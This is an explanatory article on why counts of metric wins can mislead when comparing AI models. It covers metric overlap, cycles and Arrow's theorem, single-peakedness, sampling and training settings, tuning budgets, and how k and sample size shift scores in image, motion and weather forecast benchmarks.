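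GenCast was significantly better on 99.6% of targets more than 36 hours ahead. This implies that about 32 of the roughly 37 targets it did not clearly win fall within the first 36 hours, where it won only about three quarters. If the scorecard had stopped after three days, GenCast would have won about 87% of targets with the same forecasts.

The count is still good evidence that GenCast has the better CRPS. If the two systems were equally good, a 5% significance test on 1,320 targets would produce about 33 false wins for each on average, and GenCast had about 1,283. But the 97.2% win rate doesn't measure the size of the improvement, which was 10% to 30% where GenCast improved most.

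*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports that FGN had a significantly better CRPS than its predecessor GenCast on 99.9% of targets, with an average improvement of 6.5% and a maximum of 18%. A model that was 1% better on every target could have the same 99.9%, so the average improvement is more useful.

CRPS also measures only one kind of quality, because it scores each place separately. Alet and colleagues explain that a collection of models, one for each location, can't capture how the weather in neighbouring places varies together. Such a collection could in principle have the best CRPS on every target and still be useless for forecasting the path of a storm.

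The researchers therefore ran other tests. In one, FGN predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead. The researchers also found faint honeycomb patterns in some of FGN's humidity forecasts, which they could not have detected from its 99.9% share of wins.

### What a win count assumes

Counting wins assumes that every metric deserves the same weight, that each adds separate evidence, that the size of a lead doesn't matter, and that every lead is larger than the noise. Two of the best generators in the ImageNet benchmark, pMF-H tuned on the Inception Fréchet distance and SiT-XL/2 with REPA, show that all four assumptions can fail.

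| Measure | pMF-H, tuned | SiT-XL/2 with REPA | Ahead | Gap as a share of the range across the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 0.39 | 1.03 | pMF-H | 8% |
| FD-DINOv2 (lower) | 68.44 | 75.59 | pMF-H | 1% |
| Recall (higher) | 0.42 | 0.41 | pMF-H | 3% |
| Precision (higher) | 0.26 | 0.29 | SiT-XL/2 | 11% |
| Chamfer-Fidelity (lower) | 57.52 | 55.84 | SiT-XL/2 | 6% |
| Chamfer-Coverage (lower) | 52.94 | 52.25 | SiT-XL/2 | 4% |

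Each model wins three metrics, but the tie depends on which metrics the table includes. pMF-H wins both Fréchet distances, so adding a third, computed with another encoder, might well put it ahead 4 to 3. SiT-XL/2 wins both Chamfer distances, so adding a version that averages over the five nearest neighbours might put it ahead 4 to 3 instead. One could also drop FID, because pMF-H was tuned directly for it, and SiT-XL/2 would then lead 3 to 2.

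The benchmark also lists the number of network passes each generator needs (1 for pMF-H, 250 for SiT-XL/2) and its parameter count (956 million and 675 million). Counting speed and size as two more metrics makes the tally of wins 4 to 4, even though the generated images are the same in all of these counts.

### Eight metrics, or one metric eight times

A model can win most metrics by chance. If two equally good models each have an even chance of winning each of eight independent metrics, there are 256 equally likely outcomes. Model A wins exactly six metrics in 28 of them, seven in 8 and all eight in 1, so its chance of winning six or more is 37/256, or about 14%.

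If the metrics overlap, lopsided counts become much more common:

| How the eight metrics are related | Chance that A wins six or more | Chance that A wins all eight |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 37/256 (14%) | 1/256 (0.4%) |
| Four pairs, with the two in each pair always agreeing | 5/16 (31%) | 1/16 (6%) |
| All eight always agree | 1/2 | 1/2 |

B has the same chances, so even with independent metrics, one of the two equal models wins by at least 6 to 2 in 29% of comparisons. If the metrics always agree, every comparison ends 8 to 0, and A wins half the time.

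Real metrics fall somewhere between these extremes. In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) measured how similar the metrics for generated text were at the time. They used about 270,000 scores from nine datasets covering four tasks (dialogue, image description, summarisation and translation). For any two metrics, they calculated the share of pairs of systems that the metrics ranked in opposite orders. Two unrelated metrics would disagree on about half the pairs.

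Two automatic metrics disagreed on 20% of pairs on average, while an automatic metric and a human rating disagreed on 35%. Neural network metrics from 2020 ranked systems much like the word-overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE, from 2002 and 2004. The study also included five variants of ROUGE, so a count of wins across all its metrics would have counted ROUGE five times.

Agreement between metrics is reassuring only if they agree because they are accurate. To check this, Colombo and colleagues trained a program to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics together, and the correlation between its predictions and the actual ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. Human ratings of other qualities, such as readability, predicted the actual ratings far better. They concluded that reporting several metrics that produce similar rankings adds no useful information. They left out metrics that use a large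 language model as the judge, which have since become common, so their exact figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### Small wins and large losses

A model can narrowly win most metrics while losing badly on one that matters. The ImageNet benchmark includes a version of the generator JiT-H, labelled "SIM", that its developers tuned on a Fréchet target other than the Inception one. It beats the original JiT-H by five metrics to one.

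| Measure | JiT-H, original | JiT-H, SIM |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 1.65 | 0.43 |
| FD-DINOv2 (lower) | 79.93 | 51.90 |
| Precision (higher) | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Recall (higher) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Chamfer-Fidelity (lower) | 56.58 | 52.75 |
| Chamfer-Coverage (lower) | 52.65 | 52.51 |

The tuned model wins 5 to 1, losing only on recall, which falls by more than a quarter. It wins on Chamfer-Coverage, the other measure of diversity, by only 0.14, less than 1% of the range across the benchmark. Recall can be unreliable, so the drop doesn't prove that the tuned model lost variety. Someone who needs varied pictures should still look into it, but would have no reason to if they saw only the 5-to-1 count.

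Other leads may be smaller than the noise. Recall is 0.42 for the tuned pMF-H and 0.41 for SiT-XL/2. Both figures are rounded, so the true gap could be close to zero. Treating recall as a tie would give SiT-XL/2 a 3 to 2 lead. The other five gaps are at least ten times the variation between runs that draw new images from the same trained generator. Retraining or retuning a model can change its scores by more than that variation, and sometimes changes which model wins.

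A count of wins can depend a lot on how it treats noise. In comparing GenCast with ENS, Price and colleagues also scored the average of each system's 50 forecasts by root mean squared error, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from what happened. GenCast was as good as ENS or better on 96% of targets but significantly better on only 78%.

Testing each target for significance doesn't fully solve the problem, because a few of many tests will give false results by chance. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, a study from the European weather centre, reports an even chance of getting a false result this way across three forecast experiments. It also reports that forecast scores close together in time are correlated, and that the usual corrections for this are too small, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

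### Going round in circles

Comparing models two at a time can also fail to produce a ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in the results of HELM, a public framework for testing language models. HELM ran 23 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and recorded speed and answer length as well as accuracy. These three models, from 2024 or earlier, took the formal logic exam:

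| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower) | Length in bytes (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The ranking is circular, so no model is best. The developers of each model could truthfully report that it beats one of the others on two of the three metrics.

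This circle also depends on ignoring the size of each lead. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 0.08 seconds and 0.17 bytes (less than one character), but its accuracy is 25 percentage points lower. Hardly anyone choosing between the two would call GPT-3.5 the winner.

Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Their search was broad, however. For each subject, they checked every set of three metrics out of six with every set of three models out of 22, about 30,000 combinations, and counted the subject if any one of them produced a cycle.

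Cycles are easy to find, but most small comparisons don't contain one. Across 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of metrics, the majority results formed a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 81% when the metrics were accuracy, time and length.

### A weak model that changes the order

Ranking models by average rank or mean win rate never produces a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each model gets a single number. But the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table.

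Suppose A beats B on three of five metrics and loses on the other two. Someone then adds a model D, which is worse than B on all five metrics but better than A on the two that A loses.

| | Positions on the five metrics | Average rank | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before D | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 60% |
| B, before D | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 40% |
| A, after D | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 60% |
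| B, after D | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 70% |

B is now ahead of A, although neither model has changed. Adding D, a poor model that nobody would choose, moved A down one place on two metrics and left B's rank the same on every metric.

Gordienko and colleagues also show, using the HELM results, that adding one model can reverse the order of two others. On high school world history, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average position on accuracy, time and length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude-3-Opus moved down one place on time while GPT-3.5 kept its place. In the new overall ranking, Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth.

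At least one pair of the original 15 models changed order in 44 of the 57 subjects. This is a lenient test, because 15 models form 105 pairs and a change in any one of them counts. But in the world history example, the changes were near the top of the table, where people look first.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved in 1950 that no clever rule can fix both problems. He was writing about elections and other collective choices, in which each voter ranks the options. Here the metrics take the place of voters and the models take the place of options. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule for turning the separate rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

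- It gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of rankings.
- If A is ahead of B on every metric, A is ahead of B overall.
- Whether A is ahead of B overall depends only on how A and B compare on each metric, not on any other model.
- No single metric decides every comparison whatever the others show.

Pairwise majority fails the first condition because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Average rank and mean win rate, which always produce the same order, fail the third, as the example with model D shows. Ranking models by FID alone meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because the other metrics have no effect on the order.

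Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use the rankings and ignore the scores, so a rule that uses the scores can avoid the problem. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. It changed about eight times on average when they ranked systems by the Borda count, and never when they used average scores.

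But averaging measures on different scales, such as FID and recall, brings back the problem of choosing an exchange rate between them.

### When the metrics fit a pattern

Gordienko and colleagues question the first condition of Arrow's theorem. A rule for benchmarks doesn't need to handle every possible combination of rankings, because real metrics are related to one another. They look for patterns in the rankings that guarantee a consistent majority order.

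The best known of these patterns is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if you can arrange the models along a line so that, on every metric, scores get steadily worse in both directions from that metric's best model. Ordering models by size might work, with the smallest model the fastest and one of the larger models the most accurate.

With three models, there is a simple test. The rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is never last, because that model can go in the middle of the line. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 is last on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length, so the rankings are not single-peaked. On the human aging exam, they are:

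| Model | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Each model is best on one metric, but GPT-4-0613 is never last. It beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics. GPT-3.5 also beats GPT-4-1106-Preview on two, so the pairwise majorities give a consistent order.

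The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always works when the number of voters is odd. Suppose there are five metrics, each marked on the line where its best model stands. The model at the third mark from the left beats every model to its left, because it scores better on the third, fourth and fifth metrics. It beats every model to its right because it scores better on the first three. Removing that model and repeating the argument gives second place, then third, and so on.

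The choice of metrics heavily affects how often the pattern occurs in the HELM results. HELM's several accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer. Its efficiency metrics are time and length.

| The three metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric | 82% | 99.94% |
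| One accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics | 40% | 81% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence for counting wins than they appear. The three accuracy metrics give a consistent order because they measure nearly the same thing. Two of them form a majority against any single efficiency metric, so the majority order is little more than a ranking by accuracy. A consistent order is hardest to get when the metrics measure different things, which is also when a win count would be most informative.

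Single-peakedness also becomes rarer as the table grows. With three metrics, it held in 93% of cases for three models, 59% for five and 23% for nine. It held on all 57 subjects in 41% of all the combinations of models and metrics tested.

The researchers also checked two classifier benchmarks, OpenML and PMLB. On OpenML, where the metrics were accuracy, training time and prediction time, none of the 80 datasets gave single-peaked rankings. On PMLB, where the metrics were accuracy and two measures of robustness, 7 of the 63 datasets did. Single-peaked rankings guarantee that the majority order has no cycle, but other rankings can avoid cycles too. The majority order was consistent on 40 of the OpenML datasets and 51 of the PMLB ones. On 61 of the OpenML datasets and 60 of the PMLB ones, one classifier beat all the others, which is enough for many purposes.

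Even a consistent order can depend on small differences. For the HELM cases with a consistent order on accuracy, time and length, the researchers drew random samples of the exam questions 10,000 times per subject and recalculated all three metrics. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples on average, and the whole order stayed the same in 76%.

If no model beats all the others, one suggestion is to find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choose from that group according to the purpose. If accuracy matters most, the choice would be the most accurate model in the group.

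The ImageNet benchmark shows that a clear majority winner can still be the wrong choice. The tuned pMF-H, SiT-XL/2 with REPA and the SIM version of JiT-H each rank last on at least one measure, so the rankings are not single-peaked. JiT-H still beats each of the other two by 4 measures to 2. But its recall is far lower, 0.29 against 0.41 and 0.42, so someone who needs varied images would have good reason to prefer one of the other two.

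## How the model's settings change the winner

Each score in a results table comes from one version of a model. Different training or sampling settings can change which model wins, even when the metrics and the way of counting wins stay the same.

### Three networks, six weightings

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues trained three generators of human movement to show how much a small change in settings can alter a comparison. Each is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network whose first half compresses a recording into a short code, here 16 numbers, and whose second half rebuilds the recording from that code. To generate a movement, the researchers gave the second half 16 random numbers drawn from a bell curve and a label for the desired action.

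The three models use different kinds of network. The convolutional one slides filters along the recording, the recurrent one processes it frame by frame, and the Transformer compares every frame with every other. The researchers trained all three on HumanAct12, a collection of 1,191 recordings of 12 actions such as walking, drinking and throwing. They resampled every recording to 75 frames, each holding the positions of 24 joints.

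Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

loss = α × reconstruction error + β × KL term, where α + β = 1

The reconstruction error is the gap between a recording and its rebuilt version. The KL term is the KL divergence between the distribution of the codes and the bell curve that later supplies the random numbers. If β is too small, the random numbers may fall where no training recording had its code, and the rebuilding half was never trained on such inputs. If β is too large, the codes carry little information and the movements come out alike. In his thesis, Ismail Fawaz gave both terms of a plain VAE a weight of 1. Its average pair distance was 0.07, compared with 6.86 for real recordings, so it produced nearly the same movement every time.

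The experiment used six values of β: 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. With three networks, that makes 18 trained models.

### The eight metrics

Seven of the eight metrics use features from a classifier trained on the real recordings.

| Metric | What it measures | Good value |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Gap between the real and generated features | Just above the real-data baseline |
| Density | How many balls around real recordings contain each generated one | Close to the baseline, about 1 |
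| Accuracy on generated | Share of generated movements that the classifier recognises as the requested action | Close to 1 |
| Average pair distance | Distance between random pairs of generated movements | Close to the real value |
| Per-class pair distance | The same, for pairs with the same action label | Close to the real value |
| Coverage | Share of real recordings with a generated one in their ball | Close to the baseline |
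| Mean maximum similarity | Average distance from a generated movement to the nearest real one | Slightly above the real value |
| Warping path diversity | How much movements differ in timing | Depends on the application |

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues invented warping path diversity because the classifier's features barely reflect timing. Real people in HumanAct12 start lifting the bottle at different moments, but in one generated set they all started at the same frame. The metric stretches and compresses time to match two movements as closely as possible, then averages |i − j|/√2 over all matched pairs of frames, where frame i of one movement matches frame j of the other. Two otherwise identical movements that start 10 frames apart would score about 7.

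Mean maximum similarity has the same formula as Chamfer-Fidelity, but researchers interpret them in opposite ways. A lower Chamfer-Fidelity is better because generated samples close to real ones are realistic. In the motion experiment, a low mean maximum similarity means that the model has produced nothing new. A program that copies its training data scores zero, which counts as perfect fidelity but a complete lack of novelty.

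### Which network won

The convolutional model led on most metrics at most weightings. At all six weightings, it had the highest accuracy on generated movements and the average pair distance closest to that of real movements. At some weightings, it also had the best FID and density.

But only the fourth of the paper's six charts shows it close to the real data on nearly everything. In the first three, its FID was often the best of the three models but still far from the baseline. In the sixth, its accuracy on generated movements was far below that of real ones, although the other two models did even worse. The Transformer won on coverage in the first two charts. In 17 of the 18 cases, the generated movements varied less in timing than the real ones.

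In the first chart, the recurrent model beat the convolutional one on per-class pair distance, which is supposed to measure variety within each action. But the recurrent model's FID there was so poor that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe its output as almost random, and random output is naturally varied.

The recurrent model also failed to follow its labels at every weighting, which can inflate this metric too. Suppose there are two actions whose features lie 10 apart, and two movements of the same action are typically 1 apart. A model that follows the labels has a per-class pair distance of about 1. If a model ignores the labels and produces each action half the time, half the pairs within each class will mix the two actions, so its average distance is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Its "diversity within each action" is much higher because half its movements show the wrong action.

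### How much the experiment shows

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues conclude that the best model should depend on the application. A game developer who needs many ways of performing an action would give more weight to diversity, while a clinic that shows patients how to do an exercise would give more weight to fidelity because the movements must be accurate.

That advice is sensible, but the experiment is a modest test of it. The 2024 version reports no repeated trainings, so readers can't tell whether a narrow win would hold in a second run with different random starting values. It presents the results only as radar charts, with each metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which hides the size of the gaps. If three models had FIDs of 1, 2 and 50, the rescaling would put them at 0, 0.02 and 1, and the first two would look equal.

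Some of the settings are also unrealistic, since the researchers note that VAEs usually do better with a small β. The charts appear to follow the order of the β values above, which would put the Transformer's two wins on coverage at β = 0.9 and 0.5. A reader could reasonably conclude that the convolutional model is the best of the three and only needs the right weighting. The 2025 journal version by Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compares three models on two public datasets instead of one, so its results depend less on a single collection of movements.

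Ismail Fawaz's thesis has firmer evidence because it includes numbers. He compared a plain VAE, trained without labels, with a conditional VAE, trained with them, using HumanAct12 and the same loss weights for both.

| β | FID, plain | FID, conditional | Pair distance, plain (real: 6.86) | Pair distance, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.38 | 6.39 | 6.71 |
| 0.001 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 6.42 | 6.62 |
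| 0.0001 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 6.46 | 6.39 |
| 0.00001 | 1.23 | 4.65 | 6.45 | 5.84 |

The conditional model wins clearly on both metrics in the top two rows and loses clearly on both in the bottom row. In the third row, the FID gap of 0.15 is smaller than the conditional model's standard deviation of 0.22, so it is better to call that one a draw.

The thesis also proposes a third model, a supervised VAE that learns to predict the action from the code. Its best FID was 0.53, worse than the conditional model's 0.38, but its FID never rose above 0.86 in the nine settings with a KL weight of 0.01 or less. The conditional model is the better choice for someone who can search for good settings, but the supervised model would be safer for someone with only one attempt.

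### More steps, a different winner

Changing how a trained model generates its samples can also reverse a ranking. The ImageNet benchmark by Vashist and colleagues includes DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, run with three different numbers of sampling steps. At each step, the network estimates how to make a noisy picture slightly cleaner. With fewer steps, each one has to remove more noise, and the errors are larger. VAR-d20, a model of similar size, builds its pictures from coarse to fine in 10 passes through the network.

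| Measure | VAR-d20 | DiT-XL/2, 50 steps | DiT-XL/2, 125 steps | DiT-XL/2, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 2.39 | 3.36 | 2.07 | 1.92 |
| FD-DINOv2 (lower) | 147.80 | 168.70 | 120.10 | 108.55 |
| Precision (higher) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Recall (higher) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Chamfer-Fidelity (lower) | 60.89 | 62.20 | 58.88 | 58.00 |
| Chamfer-Coverage (lower) | 55.04 | 54.82 | 54.10 | 53.91 |

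When DiT-XL/2 uses 50 steps, VAR-d20 beats it on three measures, loses on two and ties on precision. When DiT-XL/2 uses 125 or 250 steps, it wins on all six. Its FID falls by 1.29 between 50 and 125 steps, but by only 0.15 between 125 and 250.

VAR-d24, a larger VAR model with a billion parameters, beats the 250-step version of DiT-XL/2 (675 million parameters) on four measures and ties it on precision and recall. So either family can come out ahead, depending on the size of the VAR model and the number of steps DiT uses.

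IMM, from the same benchmark, shows a similar change when compared with VAR-d20:

| IMM steps | Measures on which IMM is better | Measures on which VAR-d20 is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |

A row labelled only "DiT-XL/2" or "IMM" therefore doesn't show which settings were used. Speed also matters, because 250 steps means 250 passes through the network for each picture. The version that wins on quality may be too slow for a website that generates pictures while users wait.

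### Guidance

Guidance strength has a less straightforward effect than the number of steps, because raising it typically improves fidelity at the expense of diversity. In the most common form, the diffusion model makes two estimates at each step, one for the requested class and one without any class. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = estimate without class + w × (estimate with class − estimate without class)

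At w = 1, this equals the estimate with the class. Above 1, the sampler moves further towards whatever distinguishes the class from everything else. The benchmark used DiT-XL/2 at w = 1.5.

An example with bell curves shows the trade-off. Suppose real examples of a class have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on some feature. The model's samples are too spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.25 when it gets the class label and 2.5 when it doesn't, and both are centred on 0. Guidance approximately draws from a distribution proportional to

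p(x | class)^w × p(x)^(1 − w)

where p(x | class) and p(x) are the model's distributions with and without the label. With these numbers, the guided samples have a standard deviation of 2.5/√(3w + 1).

In the table below, fidelity is the share of generated samples within 2 of the real mean, a range that contains about 95% of real examples. Diversity is the share of real examples within 2 model standard deviations of the model's mean.

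| Guidance w | Standard deviation | Fidelity | Diversity | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 89% | 99% | 0.06 |
| 1.75 | 1.00 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.69 | over 99% | 83% | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.50 | over 99% | 68% | 0.25 |

The Fréchet distance is best at w = 1.75, diversity is best at w = 1, and fidelity keeps rising with w. A rival model with a Fréchet distance of 0.04 would beat this one at w = 1 and w = 4 but lose at w = 1.75.

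Vashist and colleagues left every model at its default guidance strength, which avoids tuning some models more carefully than others. But each default is only one of many possible settings, and developers may have chosen theirs with different goals. The benchmark can't show whether weaker guidance would let a model that trails on recall catch up.

### Truncation in older GANs

Truncation had a similar role in GANs before diffusion models took over. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and during training these numbers usually come from a bell curve. One form of truncation redraws any number farther from zero than a chosen limit. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 1 reduces the numbers' standard deviation to 0.54, and a limit of 0.5 reduces it to 0.28.

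A GAN produces each picture from a list of random starting numbers. It was trained most on numbers near zero, so its pictures from those numbers tend to be better. They also resemble one another more, because their starting numbers are closer together. If the range is narrowed until every starting number is zero, the GAN produces the same picture each time.

A truncated GAN could achieve excellent fidelity even if its network had not improved, because truncation changes only the choice of starting numbers and leaves the trained weights the same.

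### Luck and tuning budgets

Training settings are harder to compare because each new combination requires another training run. The classic study is *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017). It compared seven kinds of GAN, which differ mainly in their loss functions, and one VAE on four image collections, using nearly the same network design for all of them.

For each model and collection, they trained with 100 randomly chosen combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest FID. They then retrained that winner 50 times from different random starting values and reported the average, leaving out runs that failed badly. These are five of the eight models:

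| Average FID (lower is better) | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

WGAN GP was the best of all eight models on faces but the worst GAN on digits, so a paper that tested only one of these datasets could have ranked it either first or last among the GANs.

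Random starting values also mattered. LSGAN, a GAN not shown here, averaged 87.1 on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 47.5 across runs that differed only in their starting values. A single run could therefore have scored far from the average.

Lucic and colleagues argue that most of the GANs reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that no algorithm consistently beats the non-saturating GAN from 2014. Their table supports this less firmly than their summary suggests, because WGAN has a better average score than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets. The gap is within the noise on digits, but on faces it is 13.7, several times the standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.3.

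The non-saturating GAN was easier to tune but, like the supervised VAE in the thesis, not the best when fully tuned. In a second experiment, the researchers narrowed the range of settings using the clothing collection, then tried 50 combinations from that range on each of the other collections. The narrowed range worked well on those collections for the non-saturating GAN and less well for WGAN.

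The size of the search can change the ranking because the best of many attempts improves with the number of attempts. Suppose model A's FID is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 60, depending on the settings, while model B's falls between 25 and 45. With n random attempts, the expected best score is the lowest possible score plus the width of the range divided by n + 1:

| Attempts | Expected best FID, A | Expected best FID, B |
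|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 24 | 27 |
| 19 | 22 | 26 |

B is better with one attempt and A is better with nine. If B's developers make 19 attempts and compare the result with A after three, B wins 26 to 30, although A is better when both get 19. Lucic and colleagues also found that a worse model with a large tuning budget could beat a better one with a small budget. When every model had a small budget, they could not separate the models statistically.

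Their experiments are old and used networks that were tiny by current standards, but unequal tuning still happens. The thesis tested ten combinations of loss weights for its new supervised VAE and five for each of the two models it was compared with. The supervised VAE's best score was still worse than the conditional VAE's, so the extra attempts did not change that result. If the supervised VAE had won narrowly, they would have been a reason to doubt the win.

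The 2026 ImageNet benchmark avoids new tuning by using released models, but its scores still reflect how much each developer tuned before release. Lucic and colleagues raised the same concern about recommended settings. Many users have adjusted the popular models over years, so running every model at its recommended settings can still favour the popular ones.

### Why not compare each model at its best?

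One could object that poor settings are irrelevant, because nobody would use a VAE with β = 0.9 or run DiT-XL/2 at 50 steps with enough compute for 250. On this view, researchers should compare each model at its best settings.

This works when the metrics agree on which settings are best. DiT-XL/2 is best on all six measures at 250 steps, and the conditional VAE in the thesis has its best FID and best pair distance at the same β. But IMM has its highest recall, 0.45, at two and four steps, while its other five measures are best at eight. Guidance makes the conflict worse, because the best strength in the bell-curve example could be 1, 1.75 or as high as possible, depending on the metric. In the 2026 benchmark, tuning JiT-H to lower its FID gave a version that was best by FID but worse than the original on the other five measures.

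Searching for the best settings also takes a lot of computing. In their wide search, Lucic and colleagues trained each of eight models 100 times on each of four datasets, for a total of 3,200 runs before any retraining. They estimated that reproducing all their experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time. A search on that scale is unrealistic for generators with close to a billion parameters.

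Sampling settings take less compute to search than training settings because the model needs no retraining, but the search can still be large. Generating 100,000 pictures with 250 steps takes 25 million passes through DiT-XL/2, compared with one million for VAR-d20 with its usual 10 steps. Trying ten guidance strengths raises DiT-XL/2's total to 250 million.

Giving every model the same number of tuning attempts is fairer than leaving the number unstated, though it favours models with fewer settings to adjust. Lucic and colleagues accept this because people who use the models face the same difficulty. They recommend reporting how the best FID varies with the number of attempts, so that readers can see which model suits them, whether they can make ten attempts or a hundred.

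A company choosing a generator for its own use knows its purpose and budget, so it can tune each candidate for that purpose within that budget and pick the winner. A published ranking can't do this for all of its readers because their purposes and budgets differ.

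## How the metric's settings change the scores

Whoever scores a finished model still has to choose the number of samples, the encoder, the reference set and the value of k. Some of these choices move every model's score in the same direction, which does little harm if all the models are scored with the same settings, but others change which model scores best.

### Bigger balls

Vashist and colleagues scored 10,000 pictures from iMF-XL/2, a one-step generator, against 10,000 ImageNet photographs on Inception features. They repeated the measurement with seven values of k and changed nothing else. These are five of the seven:

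| k | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage | Chamfer-Fidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 11.04 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 11.47 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 12.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 15.12 |

Each ball reaches from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour, so the ball for k = 3 contains the ball for k = 1. Precision, recall and coverage therefore cannot fall as k grows. Density changes little because its formula divides by k.

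The coverage column gives almost no information about iMF-XL/2, because at each k the model's score matches, to two decimals, the score expected of a perfect model. From k = 10 onwards the score is 1.00, so a better generator could not score higher.

Comparing precision at different values of k gives misleading results. In the ImageNet benchmark, BigGAN, a GAN from 2018, has a precision of 0.29 at k = 3. SiT-XL/2 with REPA, one of the best generators in the table, also has 0.29 at k = 1, but it has 0.57 at k = 3.

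Chamfer distance is less sensitive to k than precision is. Between k = 1 and k = 3, iMF-XL/2's Chamfer-Fidelity rises by 5% and its precision by 50%. But a 5% change can still mislead, because the gaps between good models are small. In the benchmark, DiT-XL/2 scores 58.00 with 250 sampling steps and 58.88 with 125 steps, both at k = 1. The 250-step version scores 59.64 at k = 3, so anyone who compared that with the 125-step score at k = 1 would pick the weaker version.

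The choice of k can also hide or exaggerate a fault. Vashist and colleagues repeated each of 10,000 photographs five times to make a set of 50,000 pictures, then measured recall with k = 3. Each picture's three nearest neighbours were copies of it, so every ball had a radius of zero and recall was exactly 0. With k = 5, the fifth neighbour would have been a different photograph, and recall for the same set would have been well above zero.

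### The number of samples

When Vashist and colleagues scored real photographs as if a perfect generator had made them, FID fell from 4.13 with 10,000 photographs to 0.85 with 50,000. Nearly all of the score therefore comes from the finite sample size.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, explain where the penalty comes from. The mean and covariance of a finite sample are always slightly off, and FID counts those errors as part of the gap between real and generated features. For N generated samples the expected score is roughly

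FID with N samples = FID with unlimited samples + K/N

K depends on the model. Part of it comes from errors in the mean, which add Tr(C′)/N on average, where C′ is the covariance of the generated features. This part is larger for a model with more varied output.

Giving every model the same number of samples therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose model A has a true FID of 2.0 and a K of 60,000, while B has 2.2 and 40,000:

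| Samples | FID, A | FID, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 50,000 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 200,000 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 2.2 |

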